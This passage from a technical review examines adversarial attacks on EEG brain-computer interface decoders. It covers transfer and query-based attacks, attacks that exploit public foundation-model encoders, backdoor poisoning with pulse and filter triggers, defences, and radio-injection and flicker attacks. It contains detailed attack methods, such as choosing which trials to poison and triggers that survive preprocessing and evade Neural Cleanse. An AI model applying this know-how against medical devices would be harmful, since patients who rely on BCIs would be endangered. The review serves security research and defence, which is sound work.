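If both sets of weights follow bell curves centered on zero and have a correlation of r, this shift is about r · ε‖w‖₁, or r times the shift from a direct attack. A direct attack on 22,000 samples can be about 118 times as effective as random noise, so a substitute with a correlation of 0.1 can still have about 12 times the effect of noise. The attacker can also make up for a poor substitute by using a larger ε.

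Several groups have attributed transfer to this kind of similarity between models. Zhang and Wu cite a 2018 objection that similarity is symmetrical and transfer is not. But a perturbation also has to move the trial across the target's decision boundary, and trials lie closer to that boundary in some decoders than in others. Perturbations can therefore transfer better in one direction than the other, even between models with similar gradients.

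For EEG, r depends on the person and the recording session as well as the design of the network. The shape of the brain and the position of the cap affect which electrodes pick up a response, and its timing varies between people. Two copies of EEGNet trained on different people, or on the same person on different days, may have quite different weights. Early attacks hardly tested the effect of these differences. *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), a review, notes that attacks on BCIs had mainly been transferred between models, while work on ordinary decoding also covered transfer between people, sessions, devices and tasks.

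### Knowing the training data but not the network

In Zhang and Wu's gray-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute decoder on the target decoder's training data without knowing the target's design. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent. Each decoder was trained and tested on the same person, and the attacks used the same budgets as in the white-box tests.

| Signal | Target | Clean | Perturbed using EEGNet | Perturbed using DeepConvNet | Perturbed using ShallowConvNet |
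|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 82 | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| P300 | DeepConvNet | 84 | 39 | 31 | 71 |
| P300 | ShallowConvNet | 82 | 68 | 64 | 32 |
| Error-related potential | EEGNet | 77 | 43 | 54 | 70 |
| Error-related potential | DeepConvNet | 72 | 59 | 53 | 67 |
| Error-related potential | ShallowConvNet | 71 | 68 | 65 | 48 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67 | 23 | 47 | 36 |
| Motor imagery | DeepConvNet | 53 | 51 | 37 | 36 |
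| Motor imagery | ShallowConvNet | 75 | 61 | 56 | 23 |

The attack usually worked best when the attacker's network had the same design as the decoder. Even then it was weaker than a direct attack, probably because two training runs of the same network end with different weights. The difference was largest on the error-related potentials, where each person has only 340 trials. There, an attack built on a second EEGNet reduced the first one's accuracy to 43%, while a direct attack reduced it to 24%.

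Transfer between dissimilar networks was often weak and asymmetric. On motor imagery, perturbations made with ShallowConvNet lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 31 points, while those made with EEGNet lowered ShallowConvNet's by only 14. This fits Rehman and Shafique's finding that ShallowConvNet withstands small perturbations better than EEGNet does.

Perturbations transferred better between dissimilar networks when the networks had trained on data from many people. On P300 data from a single person, perturbations made using EEGNet did 23% as much damage to ShallowConvNet as a direct attack did. This rose to 67% when both networks had trained on seven people and the attacker perturbed an eighth person's trials. Each network then had about 17,000 training trials instead of 2,000. With more data, the networks may have learned more of the same features, as the account by Ilyas and colleagues would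 suggest. If so, a decoder that works for new users without calibration may also be easier to attack through a substitute network.

In one case, on error-related potentials from new people, perturbations computed on a substitute, DeepConvNet, reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 33%, compared with 39% for a direct attack. The attack pushes each trial away from the substitute's prediction, and DeepConvNet was right 67% of the time, compared with 62% for EEGNet. Reversing more accurate predictions leaves fewer right answers, so a substitute can help an attacker by being more accurate than the target.

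Zhang and Wu also tested the Riemannian pipeline with perturbations generated from neural networks. They averaged ten P300 trials at a time and perturbed the average. The pipeline's accuracy fell from 96% to 79% with perturbations from EEGNet, 72% with DeepConvNet's and 87% with ShallowConvNet's. A direct attack had reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 4%, so they judged the transferred attacks less effective.

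About 84% of the averaged trials contained no P300, so plain accuracy understates how well the attack transferred. The pipeline's balanced accuracy fell from 89% to 64%, 55% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Random noise of the same size reduced it to 78%, so noise alone explains only part of the drop. The later attack on a Riemannian speller, which used the pipeline's own gradients, shows that weak transfer did not prove the pipeline was safe.

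Perturbations can also transfer between decoders that output a number. Meng and colleagues exchanged perturbations between a small neural network and ridge regression on the reaction-time data. Perturbations computed for the network changed ridge regression's estimates a great deal, though less than they changed the network's.

### Querying a decoder

In Zhang and Wu's black-box tests, the buyer of a BCI passes their own EEG through the decoder and trains a substitute on its outputs. To learn more about the decoder, the buyer then shifts every sample in each trial by 0.5 in the direction that raises the substitute's loss, labels the shifted trials with the decoder and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the number of labelled trials, and the researchers used two rounds.

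In the P300 experiment, the decoder was trained on recordings from seven people, and the attacker had only the eighth person's recordings. The attack was tested on trials from the seven that the decoder had not trained on. When the decoder and the attacker's substitute model were both EEGNet, accuracy fell from 76% to 40% on P300 data, from 77% to 31% on error-related potentials and from 56% to 24% on motor imagery. With ShallowConvNet as the substitute, EEGNet's accuracy on error-related potentials fell only to 72%.

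Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tried to get more information from each query. Their method starts with two trials that the decoder puts in different classes. It uses the substitute to classify their midpoint, replaces the trial in the same class with that midpoint, and repeats this up to ten times. This produces two inputs very close to the substitute's decision boundary, one on each side. The method then moves a set distance from their midpoint, in a random direction perpendicular to the line between them, so that the new inputs are spread out. Only this last input is sent to the decoder for a label.

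The new method reduced accuracy more than the old one when both used the same number of queries and EEGNet was both the substitute and the target. Averaged over all choices of attacker, accuracy fell to 41% with the new method and 47% with the old one on P300 data, 46% and 54% on error-related potentials, and 35% and 39% on motor imagery. In a separate test on P300 data, the new method needed about 3,000 queries to match the old method's result with 6,200. Better queries didn't make up for an unsuitable substitute, since both methods left EEGNet with 65% accuracy on P300 data when the substitute was ShallowConvNet.

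How much this saving matters depends on how the attacker reaches the decoder. If every query took as long as a one-second trial, 6,200 queries would take about an hour and three quarters, and 3,000 would take 50 minutes. But many of these inputs are computed, not recorded from a brain, so the attacker has to feed them directly to the decoder, which can label them all in seconds. Someone who can do this on their own headset may also be able to copy the model from it, so the attack makes most sense against a decoder on a remote server, where an operator could limit the number of queries or notice strange ones.

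Attacks on systems that identify people by their EEG also naturally involve queries. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) developed adaptive attacks that alter stolen recordings until an authentication system accepts them, without knowledge of how the system works. On six public datasets, success depended heavily on the identification method and on what people had been doing during the recording (watching stimuli, imagining hand movements or resting). The attacker submits a finished recording, so they don't have to act before a trial ends.

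### From one person to another

In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang and colleagues computed templates for one person and used them against another person's speller. The templates barely transferred between P300 spellers, which were tested on the people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. They usually worked on SSVEP spellers, although subjects 12, 22 and 25 were much more resistant than the rest.

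The researchers did not explain the P300 result. Timing is one plausible cause, because the response comes earlier in some people than in others and a P300 template has to match what the decoder learned from its user. The SSVEP speller compares everyone's signal with the same sine and cosine waves, so a template that imitates one of them should work on most people.

Liu and colleagues' universal perturbations worked on new people, but the attacker had full access to the decoder. In Zhang and Wu's black-box tests, the attacker also used one person's recordings, labelled by the target decoder, to attack others. Knowing the decoder therefore seems to matter more than having the victim's recordings. A P300 speller calibrated to its user may be fairly safe from templates made from other people's recordings as long as its model stays secret.

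### Public encoders

EEG foundation models may weaken that protection, because a private decoder built on one starts from weights that anyone can download. These models learn general features from large collections of recordings, mostly without labels. Their developers publish the encoder, which converts a trial into a list of features, and other groups adapt it to their own tasks. These groups can keep the encoder fixed and train only a linear classifier on its features, or fine-tune it by training all the parameters further.

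*SW-ProxyCE*, published in August 2026 by Cong, Liu and Wu, tests whether an attacker can use the public encoder to attack the private decoder without querying it. The attacker also has 20 labelled trials per class for the same task. The encoder provides features but no decision boundary, so the attacker has to build one from these trials.

The attack first passes the reference trials through the encoder and subtracts each class's average from its features. The remaining variation is within classes, such as differences between people or sessions, and most of it lies in a few directions of the feature space. These directions would dominate any comparison between trials, so the attack whitens the space by dividing the features along each direction by their standard deviation.

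Eighty trials in four classes can reveal at most 76 such directions, and they give poor estimates of the variance in each. Dividing by a variance that is much too small would blow up an unimportant direction. The attack therefore moves every estimated variance λⱼ part of the way towards the average λ̄:

λ̃ⱼ = (1 − ρ)λⱼ + ρλ̄, with ρ = 0.4.

After this shrinkage, it divides direction j by √λ̃ⱼ. Let z(x) be the resulting features of a trial x, centred on the average of the reference trials. The prototype p_c of class c is the average of z over the reference trials in that class. The attack compares a new trial with each prototype by the cosine of the angle between them and turns the cosines into a loss:

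L(x, y) = −log [exp(cos(z(x), p_y)) / Σ_c exp(cos(z(x), p_c))].

A single FGSM step with ε = 0.1 then raises this loss. The gradient passes only through the public encoder and the fixed prototypes.

Shrinkage mattered most for the encoder LaBraM. On motor imagery from new people, with the encoder fixed, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by 19 points without whitening, 10 with ordinary whitening and 24 with shrinkage. For the encoder CBraMod, the drops were 24, 31 and 32 points.

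Cong and colleagues tested their attack on LaBraM, CBraMod and Neuro-GPT, using four-class motor imagery, three-class emotion recognition and seizure detection. They adapted the encoder in two ways and split the data in two ways, for a total of 36 configurations. The attack lowered average balanced accuracy from 60.4% to 37.5%, a loss of 22.9 points. The loss was 31.8 points when the private decoder kept the encoder fixed and 14.0 when its owner had fine-tuned the encoder. An attack that only pushes the features away from their original values, without using the task, lowered average accuracy by 5.9 points.

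The loss in balanced accuracy depends on whether the people are new or familiar. The table gives the average loss for each group, in percentage points.

| Person under attack | Private decoder | Attack with prototypes | Attack that ignores the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Encoder fixed | 27.0 | 4.2 |
| New | Fine-tuned | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| In the training data | Encoder fixed | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| In the training data | Fine-tuned | 19.1 | 8.1 |

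A fourth encoder, MIRepNet, was far more vulnerable. Its developers had trained it specifically for motor imagery, and the attack lowered its score by 44 to 60 points, even after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that such an encoder retains more of the structure needed for the task, which also gives the attacker better prototypes.

### What the attacker still has to know

The claim that this attack needs no access to the private model is justified. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of image models, sets out strict rules for a transfer-only attacker, who may optimise the perturbation on a substitute but never on the target. *SW-ProxyCE* follows these rules, although its attacker has other advantages.

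The biggest assumption is that a real attacker would know the trial's true label, which is the movement the user was imagining. The attack uses this label as y in the loss L(x, y) and pushes the trial away from that class. The appendices replace FGSM with PGD and with a momentum method, but both still use the true label.

Some of the results would be impossible if the attacker did not know the true labels. With Neuro-GPT's encoder fixed, balanced accuracy for seizure detection in new people fell from 65% to 7%. An attacker who had to guess the labels, and guessed no better than the private decoder, could at best make the decoder output the opposite of each guess. The decoder would then be right only when the guess was wrong, which would leave balanced accuracy at about 35%. So roughly half of the 58-point loss depended on knowing the labels.

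Access to the label may also explain part of the gap between 22.9 and 5.9 points, since the simpler attack, which pushes features away from their original values, needs no label. On some data the simpler attack worked almost as well as the prototype attack. With a fine-tuned LaBraM on emotion recognition, tested on people in the training data, it reduced balanced accuracy from 86% to 46%, compared with 45% for the prototype attack and 71% for Gaussian noise. This may be the study's most realistic evidence of danger, because the attacker needed neither labels nor reference trials.

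An attacker without the true label y could substitute the prototypes' prediction, much as Zhang and Wu did with their networks, or choose a fixed target such as "no seizure" and lower the loss for that class on every trial. Both methods would be easy to test with the same encoders and data, but Cong and colleagues report neither, so the size of the effect without labels is still unknown.

In the main tests, the researchers also drew the reference trials from the same dataset and pool of people as the private decoder's training data, though they never used the same trial for both. When they attacked a decoder for one person, the 20 reference trials per class came from that person. This makes the attack closer to gray-box than a reader might expect from the term "public encoder".

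One harder test used reference trials from one person in another motor-imagery dataset, recorded with different equipment. The attack still caused a substantial loss on the original dataset, averaging 16.7 points over six decoders, compared with 20.1 in the corresponding main test. However, the outside person supplied 74 trials per class instead of 20. With 100 trials per class from the original dataset, the loss rose to 30.3 points, so changing the dataset probably weakened the attack by more than the 3.4-point difference suggests.

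The attack is also purely digital, and it isn't causal, since it needs the complete trial. Its budget of 0.1 is about 20 dB below the signal and twenty times the budget Rehman and Shafique used to defeat EEGNet. Halving the budget to 0.05 still lowered performance by 15.6 points on average. Anyone with this much access could do harm in cruder ways, such as replacing the trial with an old recording, but the public encoder lets them change the output while leaving the trace looking almost the same.

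### Comparison with image models

Transfer between image models also depends on what the models share. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs among 60 detectors of faked images. Transfer increased when the detectors shared a backbone (the main network that extracts features) or training data, and which of these mattered more depended on the attack. *STROKE* (2026), which attacks images by covering a small part of them with strokes, found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between these and transformers.

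The study suggests that an EEG attack can fail with one substitute model, or have a low average success rate over many, and still work well with another, although these detectors are not directly comparable to private models built on one public encoder. Cong and colleagues always gave the attacker the encoder from which the private decoder was built. They didn't test LaBraM's perturbations on a decoder built from CBraMod, for example, so a developer can't tell how much protection comes from keeping the choice of encoder secret. Because only a few encoders are popular, an attacker could try combining the gradients of all of them.

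### Noise and missing electrodes

Most other work on the robustness of EEG foundation models concerns ordinary disturbances. For example, *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) deals with changes in the electrode layout. In July 2026, Bagley and colleagues had described public models such as LaBraM as a growing and unaddressed risk, but they were discussing tampered training data and backdoors. SW-ProxyCE may still be the only adversarial test of public EEG encoders.

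In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) compared six foundation models with EEGNet on ten datasets. They excluded one model that failed to learn most tasks, and left two sleep datasets with few channels out of the robustness averages. White noise about three times as powerful as the signal (−5 dB) lowered balanced accuracy by 6 points for BrainOmni and by 12 to 20 points for the others. The prototype attack caused a larger average loss with a perturbation about 25 dB weaker, though it was tested on different data and a partly different set of models.

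Resistance to noise did not imply resistance to missing electrodes. When Širca and colleagues set about half the channels to zero, BrainOmni lost the most, 12.8 points. When they removed those channels from its input instead, it lost only 2.4, so most of the loss came from how it processed the zeros, not from the missing brain signal.

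## Experiments that tamper with training and calibration data

All the attacks described so far were made on decoders that had already been trained. Poisoning instead alters the recordings the decoder learns from. Crude poisoning, such as giving many trials the wrong label, makes the decoder worse at everything, so a routine accuracy test would reveal it.

A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds a chosen pattern k, the trigger, to a small number of training trials and labels them all as one target class t. The decoder f learns to associate the pattern with that class. Afterwards f(x) is the usual output for a clean trial x, but

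f(x + k) = t.

As long as nobody adds the trigger, the decoder works normally.

### Why BCIs offer more openings

BCI users often have to record new calibration sessions because brain signals change from day to day, and each session gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data. The sessions are also short, so altering a few trials can affect a sizable share of the data. In the Kaggle set, 17 trials are 5% of one person's data. Image classifiers usually learn from far larger collections, and 5% of a million pictures would be 50,000. Users also seldom look at the raw EEG, so they may not notice altered trials.

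To shorten calibration, many BCIs also learn from other people's recordings. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng et al., 2024) describes how an attacker could record genuine EEG, poison part of it and offer it as a public dataset. Download forms often ask for the user's affiliation, so the attacker would also know who had taken the data.

Some decoders adapt to a new user by labelling that user's trials themselves. One such method is SHOT, which *SAFE* lists among ways to keep the original training data private. If a test-time perturbation made such a decoder choose the wrong class, the decoder could then train on that wrong label, and the attacker wouldn't have to change any labels. The perturbation would have to fool the decoder before it adapts. An arbitrary pulse wouldn't be enough, because it hardly affects a clean decoder and most trials would get the same label with or without it. The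 experiments below don't test this attack, because in all of them the attacker sets the labels.

### A pulse as the trigger

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, used the narrow period pulse as a trigger because it is simple to generate. It has height a for a fraction d of each period T and is zero otherwise. In the main experiments, T was 0.2 seconds and d was 10%, which gives a 20-millisecond pulse five times a second. The researchers added the trigger to stored recordings before filtering.

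In each run, the poisoned trials came from one person's recordings, the test data from another's, and the clean training data from everyone else's. The attacker had to know the format and typical amplitude of the data but didn't need the clean training set. The number of poisoned trials was 5% of the number of clean ones.

| Signal | Clean training trials | Poisoned trials | Target class | Pulse height, as a share of the signal's standard deviation |
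|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential | about 2,750 | about 137 | Good feedback | 10–30% |
| Motor imagery | 4,032 | 202 | Right hand | 30–50% |
| P300 | about 7,250 | about 363 | Target | 0.5–1.5% |

The small percentages for the P300 pulses are relative to the standard deviation of the raw signal, much of which may come from slow drifts. Filtering removes these drifts, so the pulse could be a larger share of the signal the decoder receives.

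Poisoning hardly changed accuracy on clean trials. When Meng and colleagues added the pulse to test trials, decoders trained on clean data rarely gave the target class, while poisoned decoders often did. Poisoning 4% of the training trials was enough for an average success rate of 60% on error-related potentials and motor imagery. On P300 data, poisoning 1%, or about 73 trials, was enough for 80%.

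Higher pulses worked better, but the height in use didn't have to match the height in training. On the P300 dataset, any height from 0.6% to 1.5% gave similar results. The period mattered more. Pulses with a period of 0.1 seconds worked after training with 0.2-second ones, and vice versa, but success was relatively low on error-related potentials and motor imagery when either period was one second.

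The longer period probably gives the decoder less to learn from, because a two-second motor-imagery trial contains about two pulses instead of ten. The motor-imagery filter also removes about three quarters of the varying power in the widest pulses, which lasted 150 milliseconds, because that power is below 4 Hz. The main trigger has about 89% of its varying power between 5 and 40 Hz, so it passes through the filter almost intact.

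Meng and colleagues started the pulses at a random point in the cycle in each poisoned trial so that the attack would not depend on timing. The attack still succeeded far more often on decoders trained with the poisoned data than on clean decoders.

A backdoor pulse is much easier to deliver than a computed perturbation, which has to fit the decoder's existing weights. The attacker chooses a convenient waveform, and the decoder learns to respond to it during training. If the training trials contain the pulse at many different positions, the attacker can later switch it on without knowing when a trial begins. Meng and colleagues suggest that electromagnetic interference near the electrodes could produce the pulse, but left that experiment to future work.

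Ordinary preprocessing didn't reliably remove the trigger. An identical pulse on every channel disappears if the BCI subtracts the average of all channels, so Meng and colleagues also tried adding it to a random 10–30% of them. With 20% of the channels, the pulse keeps 80% of its height on those channels after the subtraction and appears upside down at 20% of its original height on the others. The attack succeeded about as often as with all channels, and sometimes more often. Artifact subspace reconstruction, a method for removing large disturbances, lowered the success rate on error-related potentials but had little effect in most other cases.

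One decoder can also contain several backdoors. For motor imagery, Meng and colleagues used a different waveform for each of four classes: a pulse, a sawtooth, a sine wave and a chirp, whose frequency changes over time. An attacker could then choose the decoder's output at the moment of use.

### Choosing which trials to poison

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the attacker could do better by choosing the trials carefully. They trained each decoder on other people's recordings, without any labels from the new user. Before training, they applied Euclidean alignment, a linear rescaling that gives each person's trials the same average covariance. If R̄ is the average of XXᵀ over one person's trials, each trial X becomes

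X̂ = R̄^(−1/2) X.

The trigger was a 200-millisecond pulse repeated once a second, again starting at random points. The attacker added it to trials outside the target class and changed their labels.

One method chose to poison the trials that a decoder trained on the same data classified most confidently. If the trigger can override strong evidence for another class, it should also override weak evidence. A related method chose the trials that would change the decoder least. Either method may choose trials that are all alike, so the researchers also combined each with a preference for trials far from their neighbours. The table gives percentages averaged over four datasets, with 5% of trials poisoned. "Chosen" means that trials were selected for both least change to the decoder and distance from their neighbours.

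| Network | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, chosen trials | Attack success, no poison | Attack success, random trials | Attack success, chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 67 | 68 | 2 | 83 | 93 |
| DeepConvNet | 68 | 68 | 1 | 68 | 89 |
| ShallowConvNet | 66 | 66 | 5 | 27 | 62 |

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy. The success rate counts only trials that the decoder classified correctly before the attacker added the trigger, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate it. The attacker didn't have to know the user's network. With 10% of trials poisoned, the success rate remained far above the unpoisoned level even when the attacker used a different network to choose which trials to poison.

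ShallowConvNet may resist poisoning because, like common spatial patterns, it mainly measures the power of filtered signals, which a small pulse changes very little. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest that it has too little capacity to learn the trigger, but this seems doubtful because EEGNet has far fewer parameters and was the easiest to poison.

The results for classical decoders support this. A support vector machine classifier using common spatial patterns almost never responded to the trigger. On one of the motor-imagery sets, the pulse was 15% as high as the signal's standard deviation and was on for a fifth of the time, so it added less than half a percent to the variance of any one channel (0.15² × 0.2 = 0.0045). Meng and colleagues also found that common spatial patterns resisted their pulse. But some classical decoders are vulnerable. A P300 decoder with xDAWN filters and a support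 vector machine gave the target class for 92% of triggered trials, even when the poisoned trials were random.

Choosing the trials also had a drawback for the attacker that the averages for neural networks don't show. On the other motor-imagery set, chosen trials lowered the classical decoder's clean accuracy from 80% to between 66% and 73%, while random ones lowered it only to 79%. The attack failed in this case, and the drop in accuracy was a visible sign of tampering.

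### A filter as the trigger

Meng and colleagues also used the channel-mixing filter W from their test-time attack as a trigger. The attacker passes some training trials through W and gives them the target label, then applies the same filter when the decoder is in use. The filter adds no pulse to the recorded signal.

The filter changes a trial's covariance matrix from Σ to WΣWᵀ. Common spatial patterns depend on this matrix, so they may not resist a filter even though they resisted the pulse.

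Euclidean alignment offers only partial protection. If the attacker filtered every trial in a session, alignment would restore the usual average covariance and leave only a rotation of the channels, which might still activate the backdoor. If the attacker filtered just a few trials, the session's average would hardly change, and alignment would leave most of the filter's effect in place.

### What a clinician would see

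In one of the motor-imagery data sets that Jiang and colleagues used, an attacker has to change only about 58 training trials. The set contains 144 trials from each of nine people, half for the left hand and half for the right. A decoder for the ninth person learns from the other eight people's 1,152 trials. The attacker picks 5 percent of these, or roughly seven per person, all from the left-hand trials, then adds the pulse to them and relabels them "right hand".

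With random poisoned trials, EEGNet's accuracy on clean trials was 75.7%, the same as without poisoning. A clinician who tested it on 144 clean trials would expect chance variation of about 3.6 percentage points either way, so even a drop of two or three points wouldn't look suspicious. The decoder would classify about 55 of the 72 left-hand trials correctly, but with the pulse added, it would label about 53 of those 55 "right hand". A decoder trained on clean data would mislabel two or three when the pulse was added.

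Accuracy tests can't reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger, but counting the labels might, since an average session would have 65 left-hand and 79 right-hand trials instead of 72 of each. A clinician with an independent record of the cues could find every changed label, but someone who had downloaded the dataset would have only the attacker's version. The experiment doesn't show that seven poisoned trials would be enough for a decoder trained on a single session, because the network here learned from all 58 poisoned trials.

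### Fine-tuning, pruning and screening

Fine-tuning on clean trials from the new user is the most natural defence because it also improves accuracy. Meng and colleagues used 10% of the new user's trials, which made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it. Jiang and colleagues used 20% and retrained the whole network. For EEGNet, the attack's average success rate fell from 83% to 48% when the poisoned trials were picked at random and from 93% to 69% when they were chosen deliberately. For DeepConvNet, it fell from 68% to 18% and from 89% to 44%, respectively.

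These averages may understate how much the amount of clean data matters. On P300 data, where 20% is about 660 trials, success against EEGNet with random poisoned trials fell from 83% to 11%. In the motor-imagery example above, where 20% is about 29 trials, it fell from 97% to 73%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the large drops to the small pulses in these two sets. Fine-tuning on the same number of trials in every set would be an easy way to separate the two explanations.

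Meng and colleagues also tried stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off 10% of the activations in each layer and is more likely to keep the larger ones. Pruning made the attack less successful but also slightly reduced accuracy. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training trials, was an unreliable defence. On P300 data, adding noisy copies raised the success of random poisoning against ShallowConvNet from 32% to 57%.

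Screening the training data would address the problem before the decoder is trained. Jiang and colleagues warn that averaging many poisoned trials could expose a fixed trigger. Starting the pulse at a random point in each trial blurs it in the average, but an average power spectrum ignores timing and might still show extra power at multiples of the pulse frequency.

Another option is to train a decoder on data from some contributors and flag trials from the others when it confidently predicts a different label. The attacker's preferred trials should stand out, because they are the ones a decoder classifies most confidently and their labels are now wrong. But with clean accuracy near 62%, as for EEGNet on the P300 set, this method would also flag many untampered trials.

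Label checks also fail if the attacker doesn't change the labels. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) examines image backdoors of this kind, called clean-label attacks. In a BCI, someone who could see the calibration screen might switch on the pulse only during right-hand cues, without opening a data file. This attack could be weaker than relabelling, because the decoder could also learn the right answer from the brain signal. But that signal is often faint, so the pulse might be easier to learn.

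### Training without sharing recordings

In federated training, people keep their recordings and send only the parameters of a locally trained decoder to a server. The server therefore can't screen the trials. *SAFE* combines the parameters by a weighted average,

θ = Σ (nₖ/N) θₖ,

where θₖ are the parameters from person k, nₖ is that person's number of trials and N is the total for everyone in that round. If ten people have equal weight, a malicious participant who wants to move the average by Δ can send a change of 10Δ.

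Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that one participant can't shift as far, such as the median of each parameter. With EEG, honest participants' brain signals also differ a great deal, so the server might ignore useful changes from an unusual user. *SAFE* includes defences meant for perturbed inputs and evaluates them on adversarial examples, so good results there are not evidence of protection against a malicious participant.

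### Defences from image classification

Neither of the two pulse studies tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP or fine-pruning, three standard defences against image backdoors. Fine-pruning permanently removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, assuming that the backdoor uses them. Meng and colleagues tried random pruning, which works differently, so their result is little evidence of how well fine-pruning would work.

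STRIP alters an input in several ways and checks whether the output stays the same, since a strong trigger should still force the target class. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest fixed pattern that makes the model assign inputs to each class, and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small.

Neural Cleanse can't work unchanged on a decoder with two classes. For each class, it finds the smallest pattern that makes the decoder choose that class. It then measures how far each pattern's size lies from the median size, divides this by 1.48 times the median of these distances, and flags values above 2. Two sizes are always equally far from their median, so both classes score 1/1.48 ≈ 0.67 however small one pattern is. Even with more classes, clean EEG decoders already have small universal perturbations, which could look like planted triggers.

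These defences also have weaknesses on images. In *Wicked Oddities*, backdoors made with selected training images resisted STRIP and fine-pruning. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports an attack that evades all three defences by using natural image features as the trigger. Neural Cleanse fails against this attack because the trigger changes from one image to the next. An EEG filter's effect also varies between trials, so Neural Cleanse would probably be worse at finding a filter than a pulse.

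## Tests on sensors, stimuli and devices in use

In nearly every experiment so far, researchers added the perturbation to data already stored on a computer. Outside a simulation, an attacker has to get it into the recording through the user's senses, the electrodes and amplifier, or the data link and software. An attacker who takes over the data link can set every sample, as most offline attacks assume, while one who makes a lamp flicker can only influence the user's brain activity.

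### Through the user's eyes

In *Adversarial Stimuli*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) tested whether flicker on a screen could disrupt a motor-imagery BCI. Seven people aged 23 to 31 played Pong while wearing a 14-channel consumer headset. They moved the paddle up by imagining throwing a ball with the right hand, and down by imagining kicking a ball with the right leg. In the attack condition, the on-screen paddle and ball flickered at 20 Hz at random intervals.

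In a warm-up with a stationary ball, players had 15 seconds to move the paddle in a given direction and could score up to 12 points. The flicker lowered the average score from 6.3 to 3.7. (The printed average is 3.17, but the seven individual scores average 3.71.) In the full game, which ended at the sixth miss or after three minutes, the average fell from 17.1 to 8.0. All seven players scored lower with the flicker in both versions.

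Because of the game's rules, the halved score exaggerates the effect. If every game had ended at the sixth miss, 17.1 hits would mean that players hit about 74% of the balls, and 8.0 hits about 57%. That drop of 17 percentage points is still large for a flicker that nobody had optimised.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also concluded that the attack does more harm under time pressure. They defined the error rate as the drop in score divided by the normal score, but for the warm-up they divided by the maximum score of 12. If their definition is used for both, the average loss is 41% in the warm-up and 51% in the full game. A paired t-test on these values gives t ≈ 1.90, below the 1.94 they required, so their data don't establish the difference.

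The main result has weaknesses too. The paper doesn't describe the order of the conditions, so tiredness may have contributed to it if the flicker always came last. The paper also doesn't compare the flicker with another visible distraction, such as a paddle that changes colour.

The cause is unclear from the EEG recordings. A 20 Hz flicker should produce a brain response at 20 Hz and its multiples, but the researchers saw no rise in power at those frequencies. Power fell in the alpha and beta bands, including the 8–12 Hz rhythm on which motor imagery depends. If the flicker had already weakened this rhythm, an imagined movement would have less of it to change. The researchers doubted that divided attention was the cause, because the ratio of beta to alpha power rose, which they took as a sign of engagement. That evidence is indirect, so distraction remains plausible.

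For image classifiers, the nearest equivalent to an attack through on-screen flicker is an altered object in front of a camera, such as a road sign with stickers on it. A camera responds to the same scene in much the same way each time, so an attacker can model it and compute which stickers will fool the classifier. A person's response to flicker, however, varies with attention, tiredness and habituation, and the attacker cannot compute a gradient from the decoder's output back through the brain to the screen.

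The stimulus can also change what the person does, whereas stickers put on a road sign to fool a classifier don't change which sign it is. If a flickering lamp makes someone look away from the letter they want, the decoder may correctly identify the letter they are looking at and still type the wrong one.

P300 and SSVEP spellers have a further weakness, because the decoder identifies the user's choice by how each symbol flashes on the screen. Suppose malicious software swapped the flicker frequencies of Y and N without changing the decoder's settings. When the user looked at Y, the brain would respond at the frequency the decoder assigns to N, and the speller would type N. The EEG would be genuine and the response full strength, so a detector would find no perturbation. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that changing the flicker frequency could affect SSVEP BCIs, but they didn't test it.

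### Through the electrodes

The wires of an EEG headset can act as unintended antennas. Radio waves oscillate far too fast to appear in an EEG recording, but an attacker can vary their strength slowly, as AM radio does. A perfectly linear amplifier would leave this slow variation attached to the fast wave, and the device would filter out both. Real amplifiers also produce a small output proportional to the square of the input. For a radio wave [1 + m(t)] cos(ωt), the slow part of the square is

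½[1 + m(t)]² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)².

The device records the slow waveform m(t) as though it came from the brain. The last term distorts the waveform, so a 10 Hz wave also produces a 20 Hz component.

Dutta (2020), in *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers for Communication*, argued that an attacker could steer an SSVEP speller with electromagnetic noise at the right flicker frequency, but took no measurements. Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, then injected radio signals into a research-grade, an open-source and a consumer EEG device without access to the data stream. They made a virtual keyboard type any character they chose, crashed a BCI-controlled drone, and made a meditation program report false mental states.

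*Brain-Hack* is strong evidence that an attacker can deliver a false signal from a distance, but weaker evidence about adversarial examples. Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, describes its method as overwhelming the EEG with fixed patterns. An attacker who can do that doesn't need a small computed perturbation, except perhaps to avoid detection.

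Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, put electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity much as a scalp does, and injected signals by radio from about a metre away. They then scaled the recorded interference to the range of a public EEG data set and added it to the segments used to test several seizure detectors. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detectors. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them.

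| Detector | Clean | 10 Hz sine wave | 10 Hz square wave | Random noise at 4–7 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99 | 47 | 50 | 67 |
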